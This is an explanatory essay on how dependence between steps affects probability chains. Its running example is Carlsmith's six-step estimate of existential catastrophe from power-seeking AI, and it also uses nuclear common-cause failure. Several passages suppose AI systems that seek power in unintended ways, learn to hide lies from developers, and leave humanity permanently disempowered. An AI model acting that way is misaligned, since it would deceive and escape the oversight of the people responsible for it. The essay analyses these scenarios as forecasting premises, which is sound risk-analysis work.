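# Dependence between the steps of a probability chain: shared factors, copulas, correlated sampling and bounds

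## Probability chains and what it means for steps to depend on each other

A probability chain is a way to estimate how likely an outcome is. The forecaster splits the outcome into steps that must all happen for it to occur, then multiplies their probabilities. The result, called the total, is the probability that all the steps happen. Safety engineers build chains like this to work out how often a series of safeguards will fail together. Forecasters also use them for events with no track record, such as a catastrophe caused by AI.

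Multiplying probabilities is sound, but people can multiply the wrong ones because steps often depend on each other, meaning that learning that one step happened changes the probability of another. Suppose two safeguards each fail one time in ten. If their failures are unrelated, both fail together one time in a hundred. If they share a power supply and fail exactly when it does, both fail together one time in ten, and multiplying 0.1 by 0.1 understates that probability by a factor of ten.

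### Joint, marginal and conditional probability

A commuter keeps a record for 100 days. It rains on 40 of them, the train runs late on 30, and both happen on 24.

The marginal probability of an event is its probability with nothing assumed about the other event. Here it is 0.40 for rain and 0.30 for a late train. The joint probability is the probability that both happen, here 0.24. The conditional probability of a late train given rain, written P(late | rain) with the bar standing for "given", is the share of rainy days on which the train was late, 24 out of 40, or 0.60. Reversing the condition gives P(rain | late), the share of late-train days on which it rained, which is 24 out of 30, or 0.80.

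Two events are independent if learning that one happened does not change the probability of the other. Their joint probability equals the product of their marginal probabilities if and only if they are independent. For the commuter, the product is 0.40 × 0.30 = 0.12, so independence would mean about 12 days with both rain and a delay. The record has 24, so the events are dependent. That alone does not show that rain delays trains, because a third factor, such as winter, could cause both.

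Correlation puts a single number on this. Write 1 for "it happened" and 0 for "it did not", and compute the ordinary correlation coefficient, which runs from −1 to 1. For yes-or-no events it comes to

[P(A and B) − P(A) × P(B)] / √[P(A) × (1 − P(A)) × P(B) × (1 − P(B))]

The numerator is the actual joint probability minus the joint probability under independence. For the commuter, the numerator is 0.24 − 0.12 = 0.12 and the denominator is about 0.224, so the correlation is 0.53.

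The correlation in this example could not exceed 0.80. The train was late on only 30 days, so even if it had rained on all of them, the joint probability would have been only 0.30. Two yes-or-no events can reach a correlation of 1 only if they have the same marginal probability. An expert who is asked how correlated two steps are "on a scale from 0 to 1" can therefore, in good faith, give a figure that is impossible for events with those marginal probabilities.

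### The chain rule

The rule that connects all this to chains of steps is the chain rule. For three events it reads

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B|A) × P(C|A and B)

The probability that every step in a chain happens is the first step's marginal probability multiplied by the probability of each later step given that all the earlier ones have happened.

The rule holds for any events, dependent or not, because it follows from the definition of conditional probability. P(B|A) is P(A and B) divided by P(A), and P(C|A and B) is P(A and B and C) divided by P(A and B). Multiplying P(A) by these two terms cancels everything except P(A and B and C). The earlier steps must have a joint probability above zero, since otherwise the conditional probabilities are undefined. The order of the steps doesn't change the result, though the conditional probabilities can be much easier to think about in one order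 than another. For the commuter, starting with rain gives 0.40 × 0.60 and starting with the delay gives 0.30 × 0.80, both of which equal 0.24.

Dependence between steps can lower the probability that they all happen, as when four cards are drawn from a shuffled deck without replacement. The first card is an ace with probability 4/52. If each card drawn so far is an ace, the probabilities for the next three are 3/51, 2/50 and 1/49. Multiplying all four gives a 1 in 270,725 chance of drawing four aces. Each card's marginal probability of being an ace is 1 in 13, and multiplying four of those gives 1 in 28,561. This overstates the chance more than ninefold because each ace drawn makes the next one less likely.

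With three or more steps, the marginals and pairwise correlations are not enough to determine the probability that all the steps happen. For example, if two fair coins are flipped independently, the steps could be "the first lands heads", "the second lands heads" and "the two coins match". Each step has probability 0.5, and every pair has correlation zero. But two heads always match, so the probability of all three steps is 0.25, twice the product of the marginals. If the third step is instead "the two coins differ", that probability drops to zero, though the marginals and pairwise correlations are unchanged. The chain rule accounts for the difference through its last conditional probability, which is 1 in the first case and 0 in the second.

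### Carlsmith's six steps

A much-discussed chain in the debate over AI risk comes from Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). The report estimates the probability that, by 2070, AI systems that seek power over humans will cause an existential catastrophe, roughly the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Carlsmith split the question into six steps and gave each a rough subjective probability, given that all the earlier steps occur.

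| Step, by 2070 | Probability given all earlier steps | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, that make and carry out plans, and that understand what power would do for those plans | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy such systems | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
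| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power in this way, with more than $1 trillion of damage in all | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. The power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the total to 5%. He did not regard it as the whole risk from power-seeking AI, because this kind of catastrophe could also happen without one of the steps. For example, somebody might build such systems out of scientific curiosity, without a strong incentive. He would have added a percentage point or two for cases like that.

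The figures in the middle column are meant to be conditional. Carlsmith marked each premise after the first with the numbers of the premises it assumes, and his comments show that he took those premises into account. He wrote that the probability of a high-impact failure in step 4 "goes up a lot" once he conditions on steps 2 and 3. The debate over the multiple-stage fallacy is about whether people who write down conditional figures manage to think conditionally.

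In one case, Carlsmith's figures show how much dependence he saw between steps. An appendix gives a shorter, three-step version of the argument that leaves out the step about incentives and puts the probability of the alignment step, number 3 in the table, at 35% instead of 40%. Carlsmith explained that without strong incentives, a flawed system is less likely to look attractive enough to deploy. Strong incentives have a probability of 80% and go with a 40% chance of step 3, so they contribute 32 of the 35 percentage points. The remaining 3 points must come from the 20% of cases with weak incentives, so step 3 has a probability of about 15% in those cases. The difference between 15% and 40% is sizeable, although the correlation it implies is only about 0.2. It has little effect on the total because strong incentives were already so likely. Using 35% instead of 40% in the six-step chain lowers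 the answer from 5.1% to 4.5%.

One can also break down the 2021 estimate by the step at which the chain to catastrophe stops. In 35% of cases, the systems never become feasible. In another 13%, they become feasible but nobody has a strong incentive to build them. The chain stops at the alignment step in 31% of cases and at one of the last three steps in about 16%. So in most cases without a catastrophe, the chain stops before any dangerous system does serious damage.

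The philosopher David Thorstad, in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, calls Carlsmith's version a leading formulation of the argument and restates its premises as unconditional claims. This doesn't change what it means for all six to be true, but it would change the percentages a good deal. The 65% on step 4 is conditional on the first three steps having happened, so it shouldn't be used as the probability of the unconditional claim that AI systems will do a trillion dollars of damage by 2070.

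These figures date from April 2021, before ChatGPT, and Carlsmith soon abandoned the 5% total. In an author's note of May 2022 he put it above 10%, without publishing new figures for the six steps. He explained the change in *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), using the chain rule. If the total is 5% and the first step is 65%, the other five steps multiply to about 8%. He had in effect forecast that, once such systems existed, he would be about 92% confident that things would turn out all right. On reflection, he expected to be much more frightened than that. Raising just the two 40% figures to 57% is enough to take the total past 10%.

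In November 2025, when he left for the AI developer Anthropic, Carlsmith wrote in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* of a "double-digit" probability that AI would destroy the future of the human species. That statement has no 2070 deadline and no list of steps, so it is not quite an update of the quantity estimated in 2021. The 2021 chain remains useful as a worked example, but not as a statement of his present view.

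Carlsmith's *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2023) reports estimates that the company Good Judgment collected for the same six steps from superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records. Their medians were 80%, 90%, 58%, 25%, 5% and 40%, which are higher than Carlsmith's own estimates for the first three steps and far lower for the last three. The product of these medians is 0.2%, but the group's median answer for the total was 1%. The chain rule constrains each forecaster's own figures, but the median of a group's totals can differ from the product of its medians, so the gap need not mean that anyone multiplied badly. A chain assembled from group medians may therefore not match the beliefs of any single member.

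### The two-state example

A toy case with three steps shows what dependence does to a total more clearly than Carlsmith's steps, which are too many and too hard to check. Suppose alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend, is either hard or easy, with equal probability, and nobody knows which. The steps might be that developers deploy a misaligned system, that it does great damage, and that people fail to contain it. Each step has probability 0.8 if alignment is hard and 0.2 if it is easy, and in either case the steps are independent of each other. These numbers are invented to make the arithmetic easy.

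The marginal probability of each step is half of 0.8 plus half of 0.2, which is 0.5. A forecaster who multiplies the three marginals gets 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125.

Suppose 500 of 1,000 imagined worlds are hard and 500 are easy. In a hard world, all three steps happen with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512, which gives 256 worlds. In an easy world, the probability is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, which gives 4. All three steps therefore happen in 260 of the 1,000 worlds, so the true probability is 0.26. The forecaster's estimate was less than half of that, even though every marginal was exactly right.

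The calculation went wrong because 0.5 is an average over two kinds of world and is not the right probability in either. If the first step happens, that is evidence about which kind of world this is. The step happens in 400 of the hard worlds and only 100 of the easy ones, so seeing it raises the probability that alignment is hard to 0.8, and the probability of the second step rises from 0.5 to 0.68. The correlation between any two steps is only 0.36, but the probability that all the steps happen is more than twice the product of the marginals.

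All of this is dependence between events, and it would remain even if everyone knew the 0.8 and the 0.2 to be exact. Estimates can also depend on each other. A forecaster who is unsure of the probabilities may suspect that if the figure for one step is too low, the figure for another is too low as well. Carlsmith tested his estimates by trying low and high values for his six steps, which gave totals from about 1% to about 40%. That range doesn't measure how much more likely one step makes the next.

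## Whether properly conditional probabilities already account for dependence

The chain rule holds for dependent events too, so the product of properly conditional probabilities is the correct probability for the whole chain and needs no correction for correlation. Each probability is properly conditional if the forecaster assumes the earlier steps have happened and fully accounts for what that implies about shared factors, such as how hard alignment is.

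For a perfect reasoner, estimating a probability "given" an earlier step includes taking into account what that step reveals about the rest of the world. People have to do this separately, and they can imagine the step happening while still picturing the rest of the world exactly as before. Much of the argument about probability chains is over how often this happens.

### Why the product comes out right

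In the two-state example, conditioning on the first step raises the chance that alignment is hard from 50% to 80%. The second step then happens in 320 of the 400 remaining hard worlds and 20 of the 100 remaining easy ones, so alignment is hard in 94% of the worlds where both steps happen.

| Step | Probability that alignment is hard, given the earlier steps | Probability of the step, given the earlier steps | Running product |
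|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| 3 | 0.94 | 0.765 | 0.26 |

The product is 0.26, the same answer as counting worlds, and the calculation includes no correlation term. A forecaster who imagines each step happening but leaves the chance of hard alignment at 50% gets 0.125 again.

The same reasoning works for any shared factor and any number of steps. Write θ for the factor and q_k(θ) for the probability of step k when the factor has the value θ. Suppose that for any fixed θ the steps are independent. The probability of all n steps is then the product of the q's for each θ, and the total is the average of that product:

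Total = E[q₁(θ) × q₂(θ) × … × qₙ(θ)]

E stands for an average over the original distribution of θ, meaning what the forecaster believes before any step has happened. The conditional probability of step k is the probability of the first k steps divided by the probability of the first k − 1:

P(step k | all earlier steps) = E[q₁(θ) × … × q_k(θ)] / E[q₁(θ) × … × q_(k−1)(θ)]

Multiplying these fractions together leaves the total, through the same cancellation as in the chain rule.

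Each fraction is itself an average of q_k(θ), but a weighted one. A value of θ counts in proportion to its original probability times q₁(θ) × … × q_(k−1)(θ), the probability that all the earlier steps would happen if θ had that value. By Bayes' rule, those weights are the distribution of θ updated on the earlier steps. The marginal probability of step k averages the same q_k(θ) over the original distribution. The gap between the two is

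P(step k | all earlier steps) − P(step k) = Cov[q₁(θ) × … × q_(k−1)(θ), q_k(θ)] / E[q₁(θ) × … × q_(k−1)(θ)]

where Cov, the covariance, is positive if values of θ that favour the earlier steps also tend to favour step k. For the second step of the example it is 0.09, and 0.09 / 0.5 = 0.18, which is the rise from 0.5 to 0.68. If the factor makes no difference to step k, the gap is zero. If conditions that favour the earlier steps work against step k, the gap is negative and conditioning should lower the figure.

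Sometimes one step also affects the next directly, as when a trillion dollars of damage frightens governments into acting. Then q_k(θ) must be the probability of step k given both θ and the earlier steps, and the same cancellation still occurs.

### Whether people give conditional figures

The best-known criticism of probability chains comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on AI risk. In 2016 he described the "multiple-stage fallacy", in which someone lists the stages an outcome has to pass through, gives each a probability, multiplies them, and gets a number that is far too small. His example was Nate Silver's 2015 forecast, which gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination by assigning 50% to each of six stages. Yudkowsky suspected that Silver had estimated the later stages from what he believed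 about Trump at the time, rather than from what he would believe after seeing Trump get through the earlier ones.

Yudkowsky also complained that people overlook alternative routes to the outcome and are reluctant to assign near-certain probabilities. Both mistakes can make a chain's estimate wrong even if its steps are independent, so they are not really about dependence.

Using marginals in place of conditionals can produce absurd results. Suppose a large jar of jelly beans is all red, all green or all blue, with equal probability. The chance of drawing 100 blue beans is 1 in 3, because if the first bean is blue, the other 99 must be too. Multiplying the 100 marginal probabilities of 1/3 instead gives about 2 in 10⁴⁸.

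The conditional probabilities in that example, one 1/3 followed by ninety-nine 1s, multiply to exactly the right answer, so multiplying them was not the mistake. Some people still talk as if it were, an error nicknamed the "multiple stage fallacy fallacy". Yudkowsky encouraged this a little by advising people never to reason in this style. His reasons justify distrusting the figures people put into the chain rule, but not avoiding the rule altogether. A forecaster who skips the chain and guesses the total still has to judge how the same events depend on each other, and that judgment is less visible.

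Besides Silver, Yudkowsky criticized Jeff Kaufman, who had estimated the odds that cryonics would work, meaning that future doctors could revive people frozen after death. Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, replied that his probabilities were already conditional and that he had explained this in a footnote. For example, his probability that the cryonics company would go out of business assumed that society had not already collapsed.

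Kaufman also pointed out that businesses routinely multiply the rates for successive stages, with decent results, to estimate how many website visitors will buy something. This is a fair defence of the arithmetic, but conditional probabilities are unusually easy to get in this case. If 200 of 1,000 visitors put something in their basket and 50 of those 200 pay, the rates are 20% and 25%. The 25% is already conditional because the business measured it among people who had filled a basket. Those people are keener than the average visitor, but the business doesn't have to estimate by how much. A forecaster of a one-off catastrophe has no such count and has to estimate the whole adjustment by judgement.

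### Whether people update far enough

Yudkowsky also wrote that even people who know they should condition update less on a success they imagine than they would on one they saw. Kaufman agreed, calling this "a real downside" of the method and a reason to take its forecasts less seriously, though he had tried to allow for it. For instance, he thought it unlikely that running a revived mind on a computer would prove too expensive, because a world that had managed to scan brains would probably have very cheap computing.

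A commenter on Yudkowsky's post pointed out a further dependence between the steps. Kaufman's figures implied only about a 3% chance that the freezing and the decades of storage would go well. If they did, the most likely explanation might be that cryonics had become a big, successful industry, which would make it much more likely that somebody would develop the technology for revival. To condition properly, Kaufman would have had to look for explanations like this behind each of about 30 figures. The commenter doubted that anyone could do this, and it does seem a lot to ask.

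An experiment in *Contingent Belief Updating* (Aina, Amelio and Brütt, 2024) bears fairly directly on Yudkowsky's claim. In it, 450 people guessed which of two equally likely bags a computer had chosen, knowing how many blue and orange balls each bag held. Some saw the colour of a ball drawn from the chosen bag before they answered. Others had to say what they would believe if the ball were, for example, blue. The answers of people who saw the ball differed from the Bayes' rule answer by 7.2 percentage points on average. Those of people who imagined it were off by about 4 points more.

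The people who imagined the ball also reacted too weakly. Aina and colleagues measured responsiveness as an exponent on the strength of the evidence, where 1 is correct. The exponent was 0.76 for those who saw the ball and 0.63 for those who imagined it. At 0.63, evidence that should shift the odds by a factor of 4 shifts them by a factor of only about 2.4.

A third group gave answers for both colours side by side. Their errors were about 2.4 points larger than those of people who had seen the ball, but the difference largely went away when the two colours were equally informative. So comparing "if it happens" with "if it doesn't" may help in some cases. Of the 38 academic economists who made predictions before the experiment, only one expected this group to be less accurate than the people who saw the ball.

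In the two-state example, reactions this weak (an exponent of 0.63) would make the three probabilities 0.5, 0.62 and 0.71, and their product 0.22. That is below the correct 0.26, but much nearer to it than to the 0.125 that comes from not updating at all. On this evidence, a forecaster who really tries to condition will make most of the needed correction.

I would not rely too heavily on that experiment for forecasts about AI, because the participants knew exactly what was in each bag. A forecaster has to think up the possible worlds unaided and then judge how likely each step is in each of them. If it never occurs to the forecaster that cryonics might become a big industry, the exponent on that piece of evidence is zero.

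*Failures of Contingent Thinking* (2020) models why people might reason differently about an event they have seen than about one they only imagine. In the model, learning that an event has happened always improves a person's reasoning about what follows, because the event rules out some possibilities. People can also notice an implication ("if this, then that") without new outside information. Forecasters have only this second kind of learning, but it may still improve their reasoning.

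Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, raised the same worry about a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares. The reviewer multiplied the probabilities of five conditional stages to get a 2.6% chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI, and defended the figure by saying that each stage took the earlier ones as given. Harms replied that telling yourself you are conditioning doesn't mean you have done it. He objected in particular that the reviewer took an "outside view" of each stage, relying on a general sense of how uncertain such things are, when the question at each stage is about a very particular world.

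Harms illustrated this with a chain running the other way. To survive the next hundred years of superintelligent AI, humanity has to survive 2026, then 2027, and so on. Someone who knows little about 2093 might think a 99% chance of surviving that year is reasonable. If the chance is 99% for each of the hundred years, humanity has a 63% chance of dying out within the century.

But 67 years of survival would be strong evidence that the danger was small. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is an 80% chance that the world is safe and a 20% chance that it carries a 5% risk of extinction every year. The risk in the first year is 1%, as in Harms's example. Each year of survival makes the dangerous case less likely, and by 2093 the conditional risk is about 0.04%. The risk over the whole century is about 20%, not the 63% implied by a constant annual risk of 1%. Failing to update made survival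 look too unlikely, and so overstated the risk of catastrophe. The multiple-stage fallacy can therefore favour optimists or pessimists, depending on which outcome someone has divided into stages.

### When the shared factor is who is right

A shared factor can be whether a particular person or school of thought understands the subject, rather than a fact about technology. *Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023), a post on the forum LessWrong, attributes low totals mostly to overlooking this factor. People usually build such chains because somebody else thinks the outcome likely. Each step that happens is then evidence for the other person's way of thinking, including the parts that the forecaster doesn't understand or can't reproduce. The post compares this to a trader who loses money betting against the market on Microsoft, then Walmart, then Pfizer. That trader should be nervous about doing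 the same with Boeing, even if the reasons for the four trades are unrelated.

Suppose each of three steps has a probability of 0.2 on a forecaster's own view and 0.8 on a rival's view. The forecaster gives the rival a 10% chance of being right, so the first step has a probability of 0.26. If the first two steps happen, the chance that the rival is right rises to 64%, and the third step should get a probability of 0.58. The probability of all three steps is therefore 5.8%. Multiplying the marginals would give 1.8%, and ignoring the rival would give 0.8%. Nearly nine-tenths of the 5.8% comes from the possibility that the rival is right.

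Soares had made much the same point about Carlsmith's six steps in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. He argued that the future usually surprises people, so if it neatly followed the first couple of stages that somebody had named in advance, that person was probably on to something, and the later stages should get much more confident probabilities. Carlsmith agreed. He saw little connection in the world itself between, say, how hard alignment is and how well society responds to the problem. He thought the steps were more likely to be linked by something like "Eliezer is right about stuff".

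None of this establishes that Carlsmith's own figures were too low. In the LessWrong post, the probabilities that reviewers of his report gave for the six steps were positively correlated for 13 of the 15 pairs of steps. Reviewers who were more pessimistic about one step tended to be more pessimistic about others. This kind of disagreement between reviewers could occur even if every one of them had conditioned perfectly, and the post itself put almost no weight on it.

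Carlsmith's 2021 report listed updating too little among its possible biases, and he intended the three-step version in the appendix partly to guard against this. That version also gave a total of about 5%. The check is weak, as he more or less admitted, because he was already used to thinking in terms of the six steps and had tried to keep all his versions consistent.

### Counting the dependence twice

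If each probability in a chain is already conditional on the earlier steps, raising the total to adjust for correlation is a mistake, because it counts the dependence twice.

Suppose an analyst receives the figures 0.5 and 0.68 for the first two steps of the two-state example, knows that the correlation between those steps is 0.36, and treats the figures as marginals. The formula for correlation between yes-or-no events then gives a joint probability of

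0.5 × 0.68 + 0.36 × √(0.5 × 0.5 × 0.68 × 0.32) = 0.42

The correct figure is 0.34, the plain product. A joint probability of 0.42 would require the second step to have an 85% chance once the first has happened. But its chance is only 80% even if everyone knows for certain that alignment is hard, so learning about alignment could not justify 0.42.

Applying the same adjustment, with the same correlation, to Carlsmith's third and fourth steps would raise his 65% for the fourth to 86% and his total from 5.1% to 6.8%. His 65% already included an increase to allow for the steps before it.

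A critic may still think he raised it too little. That is a legitimate argument for a higher total, but the critic has to show why the estimate at that step is too low and roughly by how much. Pointing out that the steps are correlated doesn't show either. The correction can also go downwards. A trillion dollars of damage from power-seeking AI would be a sign that the systems are dangerous and that people are bad at controlling them, but it would also alarm everyone who could do something about it. A good estimate for the next step has to take both effects into account.

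### Finding out which kind of figure a forecaster gave

The right treatment depends on what the forecaster's figures mean. Asking whether a figure was conditional will usually get a yes, so it is more revealing to ask for the step's probability in three cases: the earlier step succeeded, it failed, or its outcome is unknown. The third answer has to be the average of the first two, weighted by the chances that the earlier step succeeded or failed. In the two-state example, the second step has probability 0.68 if the first happened, 0.32 if it didn't, and 0.5 if nobody knows. A forecaster who answers 0.5 in all three cases either thinks the steps are independent or hasn't conditioned.

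To tell those apart, one can first ask about the factor rather than the step: "If the second step had happened, how hard would you think alignment is, and whose judgment would you trust more than you do now?" Someone who believes that hard alignment makes every step likelier, but whose view of alignment would not change, has imagined the event without updating on it.

Another useful question is how likely the first step is to have happened, given only that the second did. The first step's marginal probability times the probability of the second given the first must equal the second's marginal probability times the probability of the first given the second. This check doesn't work where the later step logically requires the earlier one, as with several of Carlsmith's, because the probability of the first given the second is then 100% by definition. A forecaster's answers to these questions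 can also all be consistent but wrong, because they can rest on a badly mistaken view of the world.

### What a correct product leaves out

Even a perfect set of conditional probabilities gives the probability of the whole chain only under present beliefs. It doesn't show how that probability should change when those beliefs change.

Suppose that, in the two-state world, new research raises the chance that alignment is hard from 50% to 80%. The probabilities of the three steps rise from 0.5, 0.68 and 0.765 to 0.68, 0.76 and 0.79, and the total rises from 0.26 to 0.41. The later figures rise along with the first because a forecaster who starts out more worried about alignment will also be more worried after each step. Somebody who has only the three original figures can't work out the new total. The obvious approach is to raise only the first figure, because the others are "already conditional",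 but this gives 0.35.

The three figures alone don't show that there is a shared factor. The probabilities could also be exactly 0.5, 0.68 and 0.765 if the first step were a coin flip and each step directly made the next one easier. News about alignment might then not change any of these probabilities.

Policies raise the same difficulty. Suppose a research programme makes alignment easier, so that the chance of the hard world falls from 50% to 25%. The first step's probability then falls to 0.35. Changing only that figure gives a total probability of 0.18, but the correct total is 0.134 because the programme also makes the later steps less likely.

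Reusing the old conditional probabilities can also cause an error in the other direction. If safety tests stopped every deployment of a misaligned system in the easy world but none in the hard one, the probability of the first step would fall from 0.5 to 0.4. Multiplying by the old conditional probabilities would give a total of 0.21, but the true total would fall only from 0.26 to 0.256. The tests would prevent cases that were unlikely to end badly anyway, and any misaligned system still deployed would be in the hard world, where each later step has a probability of 0.8.

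In his exchange with Soares, Carlsmith suggested that if some underlying factor drives the correlations between premises, a good version of the argument should make that factor a premise. He named as candidates the timing of advanced AI, the speed of its takeoff and the general competence of civilisation. He added that the argument must also count the cases in which the factor turns out favourably and the catastrophe happens anyway. In the two-state example, that means adding 0.5 × 0.8³ for the hard world and 0.5 × 0.2³ for the easy one. News about alignment then changes only the two 0.5s.

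## Shared factors behind several steps

Making the underlying factor a premise, as Carlsmith suggested, turns a chain into a shared-factor model. To build one, a forecaster lists the possible values of the factor θ, gives each a probability, and states q_k(θ), the probability of each step k, at every value. As before, the steps are independent given θ but can depend on each other when θ is unknown.

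If raising θ makes no step less likely, the total can't be lower than the product of the marginals, however many steps there are. If raising θ makes some steps more likely and others less likely, the total can be higher or lower than the product.

Statisticians call this structure a hierarchical model. The lower level describes the steps for a given θ, and the upper level is a distribution over θ. A forecaster who is unsure about that distribution can add a third level, but averaging over it leaves a single distribution over θ. Starting with that single distribution would give the same total.

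### Common-cause failure

Nuclear engineers have used models like this since the 1970s. A reactor might have three cooling pumps where one would do, and the obvious way to calculate the chance that all three fail is to multiply their failure probabilities. Zio (2025) warns in lecture slides that dependent failures can defeat such redundancy, and that leaving them out grossly underestimates the risk. One of his examples is the 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, which burned through cables serving many safety systems. Rausand and Lundteigen's *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)* traces the first guideline on modelling such failures to WASH-1400, a US study of reactor safety from the same year.

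The simplest of these models is the beta-factor model. It assumes that a fraction β of each component's failures comes from a cause that disables every copy, and that the remaining failures are independent. Suppose each pump fails to start one time in 100 and β is 0.1. The common cause then strikes one time in 1,000, and each pump fails on its own about nine times in 1,000. Two pumps fail together with probability

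0.001 + 0.009² ≈ 0.00108

| Pumps | All fail, if failures are independent | All fail, if β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 925 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000,000 | about 1 in 1,000 |

The third pump adds almost no safety here, because nearly all the remaining risk comes from the common cause. If the pumps failed independently, it would make the system a hundred times safer. An engineer would do better to spend the money on separate power supplies for the first two pumps.

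The shared factor θ has two values. Either the common cause is present and every pump fails, or it is absent and each pump fails with probability 0.009. The correlation between any two pumps is about 0.1, and for rare failures β is roughly equal to this correlation. Even a correlation this small can make a calculation that multiplies small probabilities badly wrong.

Zio distinguishes common-cause failures from cascading ones, in which one component's failure puts more load on the others, as in the 2003 blackout in the north-eastern United States. A shared factor doesn't capture a cascade, because one power line's failure makes another's more likely even given full knowledge of the grid's state beforehand. The same is true of chains about AI when one step directly causes or prevents the next.

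Engineers can estimate β from records of many similar pumps. Forecasters of AI catastrophe can't estimate it this way, because there are no records of many worlds that built advanced AI.

### When every step has the same unknown probability

The pumps' factor is either present or absent. In the simplest continuous model, all the steps have the same probability q, and nobody knows what q is. A convenient way to describe the uncertainty is a Beta distribution, which has nothing to do with the β of the pumps. It has two positive parameters, a and b, and its density is proportional to

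q^(a−1) × (1 − q)^(b−1)

The mean of q is a/(a + b), so every step has this marginal probability. The larger a + b is, the more tightly q clusters around that mean. If a and b are both 1, every value of q between 0 and 1 is equally likely.

The correlation between two steps takes two lines. Both happen with probability E[q²], and the product of their marginals is E[q]², so their covariance is the variance of q. For a Beta distribution that is ab / [(a + b)² × (a + b + 1)]. Each step is a yes-or-no event with probability a/(a + b), so its own variance is ab / (a + b)². Dividing the first by the second gives

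Correlation between any two steps = 1 / (a + b + 1)

Now suppose the first k steps have happened. For a given q, the probability of that is q^k. By Bayes' rule, the new density is proportional to the old one times q^k, which is q^(a+k−1) × (1 − q)^(b−1). That is another Beta distribution, with a + k in place of a, so

P(next step | the first k steps happened) = (a + k) / (a + b + k)

With a = b = 1, the conditional probabilities are 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, 4/5, 5/6 and 6/7. Their product, the probability that all six steps happen, is 1/7, or about 14%. Multiplying six marginals of 1/2 instead gives 1/64, or about 1.6%. To get the 1/7 without algebra, we can draw a random number between 0 and 1 for q and another for each step, and let a step happen if its number is below q. All six steps then happen only if q is the largest of the seven numbers, and each of the seven is equally likely to be the largest.

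The correlation in that case is 1/3, but much weaker correlation can still matter in a chain with many steps. With a = b = 10, the correlation is below 0.05, which most people would ignore. Six steps then have a joint probability of 2.8%, which is still 1.8 times the product of the marginals.

Here too, the correlation between pairs doesn't determine the chance that all of them fail. A Beta distribution with a = 0.09 and b = 8.91 gives pumps that fail one time in 100 with a correlation of 0.1, nearly the same as in the beta-factor model. But the chance that three of them fail together is about 1 in 4,800, compared with 1 in 1,000 in the beta-factor model. The beta-factor model assumes that a common cause always disables every pump, while the Beta distribution allows for conditions that make failure more likely but not certain. Engineers have more elaborate models for causes that disable only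 some of the redundant components.

A single shared q also can't produce negative correlation, because the covariance between any two steps is the variance of q, which is never negative. No distribution over q can therefore reproduce drawing four aces from a shuffled deck, where each ace drawn makes the next less likely.

The sequence 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 does not apply directly to Carlsmith's steps, because they differ too much from one another. For example, success at building powerful AI is poor evidence about whether anyone can contain it. To represent a chain like his, the shared factor has to be more specific than "how likely steps are to happen", and each step's probability has to depend on it in its own way.

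### Alignment difficulty

The difficulty of alignment is the obvious candidate for a shared factor, and several people have tried to put it on a scale. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) considered optimistic scenarios, in which current techniques are enough, intermediate ones that need a lot more work, and pessimistic ones in which alignment is impossible. It gave no probabilities for them. Chris Olah, one of Anthropic's founders, drew a finer scale that runs from trivial, through the difficulty of building a steam engine, the Apollo programme and solving P versus NP, to impossible.

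Sammy Martin's *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* (2023) ranks possible worlds by which technique is enough to align AI. At level 2, training systems on human ratings of their behaviour is enough. At level 4, people need AI help to supervise AI. At level 6, they also need tools that look inside the system for signs of deception. By level 8, experiments are too dangerous or come too late, so people have to work out the theory in advance. At level 10, nothing works. Martin calls the scale ordinal, meaning that the levels have an order but no fixed distance between them, and suspects big jumps from 5 to 6 and from 7 to 8. A forecaster can still assign a probability to each level, and to each step given that level, but averaging the levels into a single difficulty such as 5.5 makes no sense.

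How hard alignment is should affect Carlsmith's six steps very unequally:

- **Step 1**, whether such systems become feasible, hardly depends on it, since a system can be capable without being aligned.
- **Step 2**, strong incentives, is shielded by definition. Carlsmith explains in a footnote that if people want tables and the only tables anyone can make are flammable, there are incentives to build flammable tables.
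- **Step 3** is close to a statement about difficulty, but not identical to it. It compares aligned systems with misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy. If misalignment were impossible to fix but easy to spot, step 3 could fail. The levels of Martin's scale that involve deception are the ones that raise it most.
- **Step 4**, a trillion dollars of damage, becomes likelier because patches are less likely to hold. Carlsmith's example is a system that developers punish for lying, which may learn only to avoid lies that they would detect.
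- **Step 5**, humanity losing power for good, becomes likelier for a related reason. If aligned systems are costlier or weaker than misaligned ones, the people trying to contain the damage have worse tools.
- **Step 6** might rise slightly, because badly misaligned systems would probably create a worse future than nearly aligned ones. At 95% it has little room to rise.

The table below puts invented numbers on this. Steps 1, 2 and 6 keep Carlsmith's figures throughout.

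| Alignment is | Chance | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Total for all six steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| easy | 50% | 10% | 30% | 10% | 0.15% |
| moderately hard | 30% | 60% | 60% | 30% | 5.3% |
| very hard | 20% | 85% | 80% | 50% | 16.8% |

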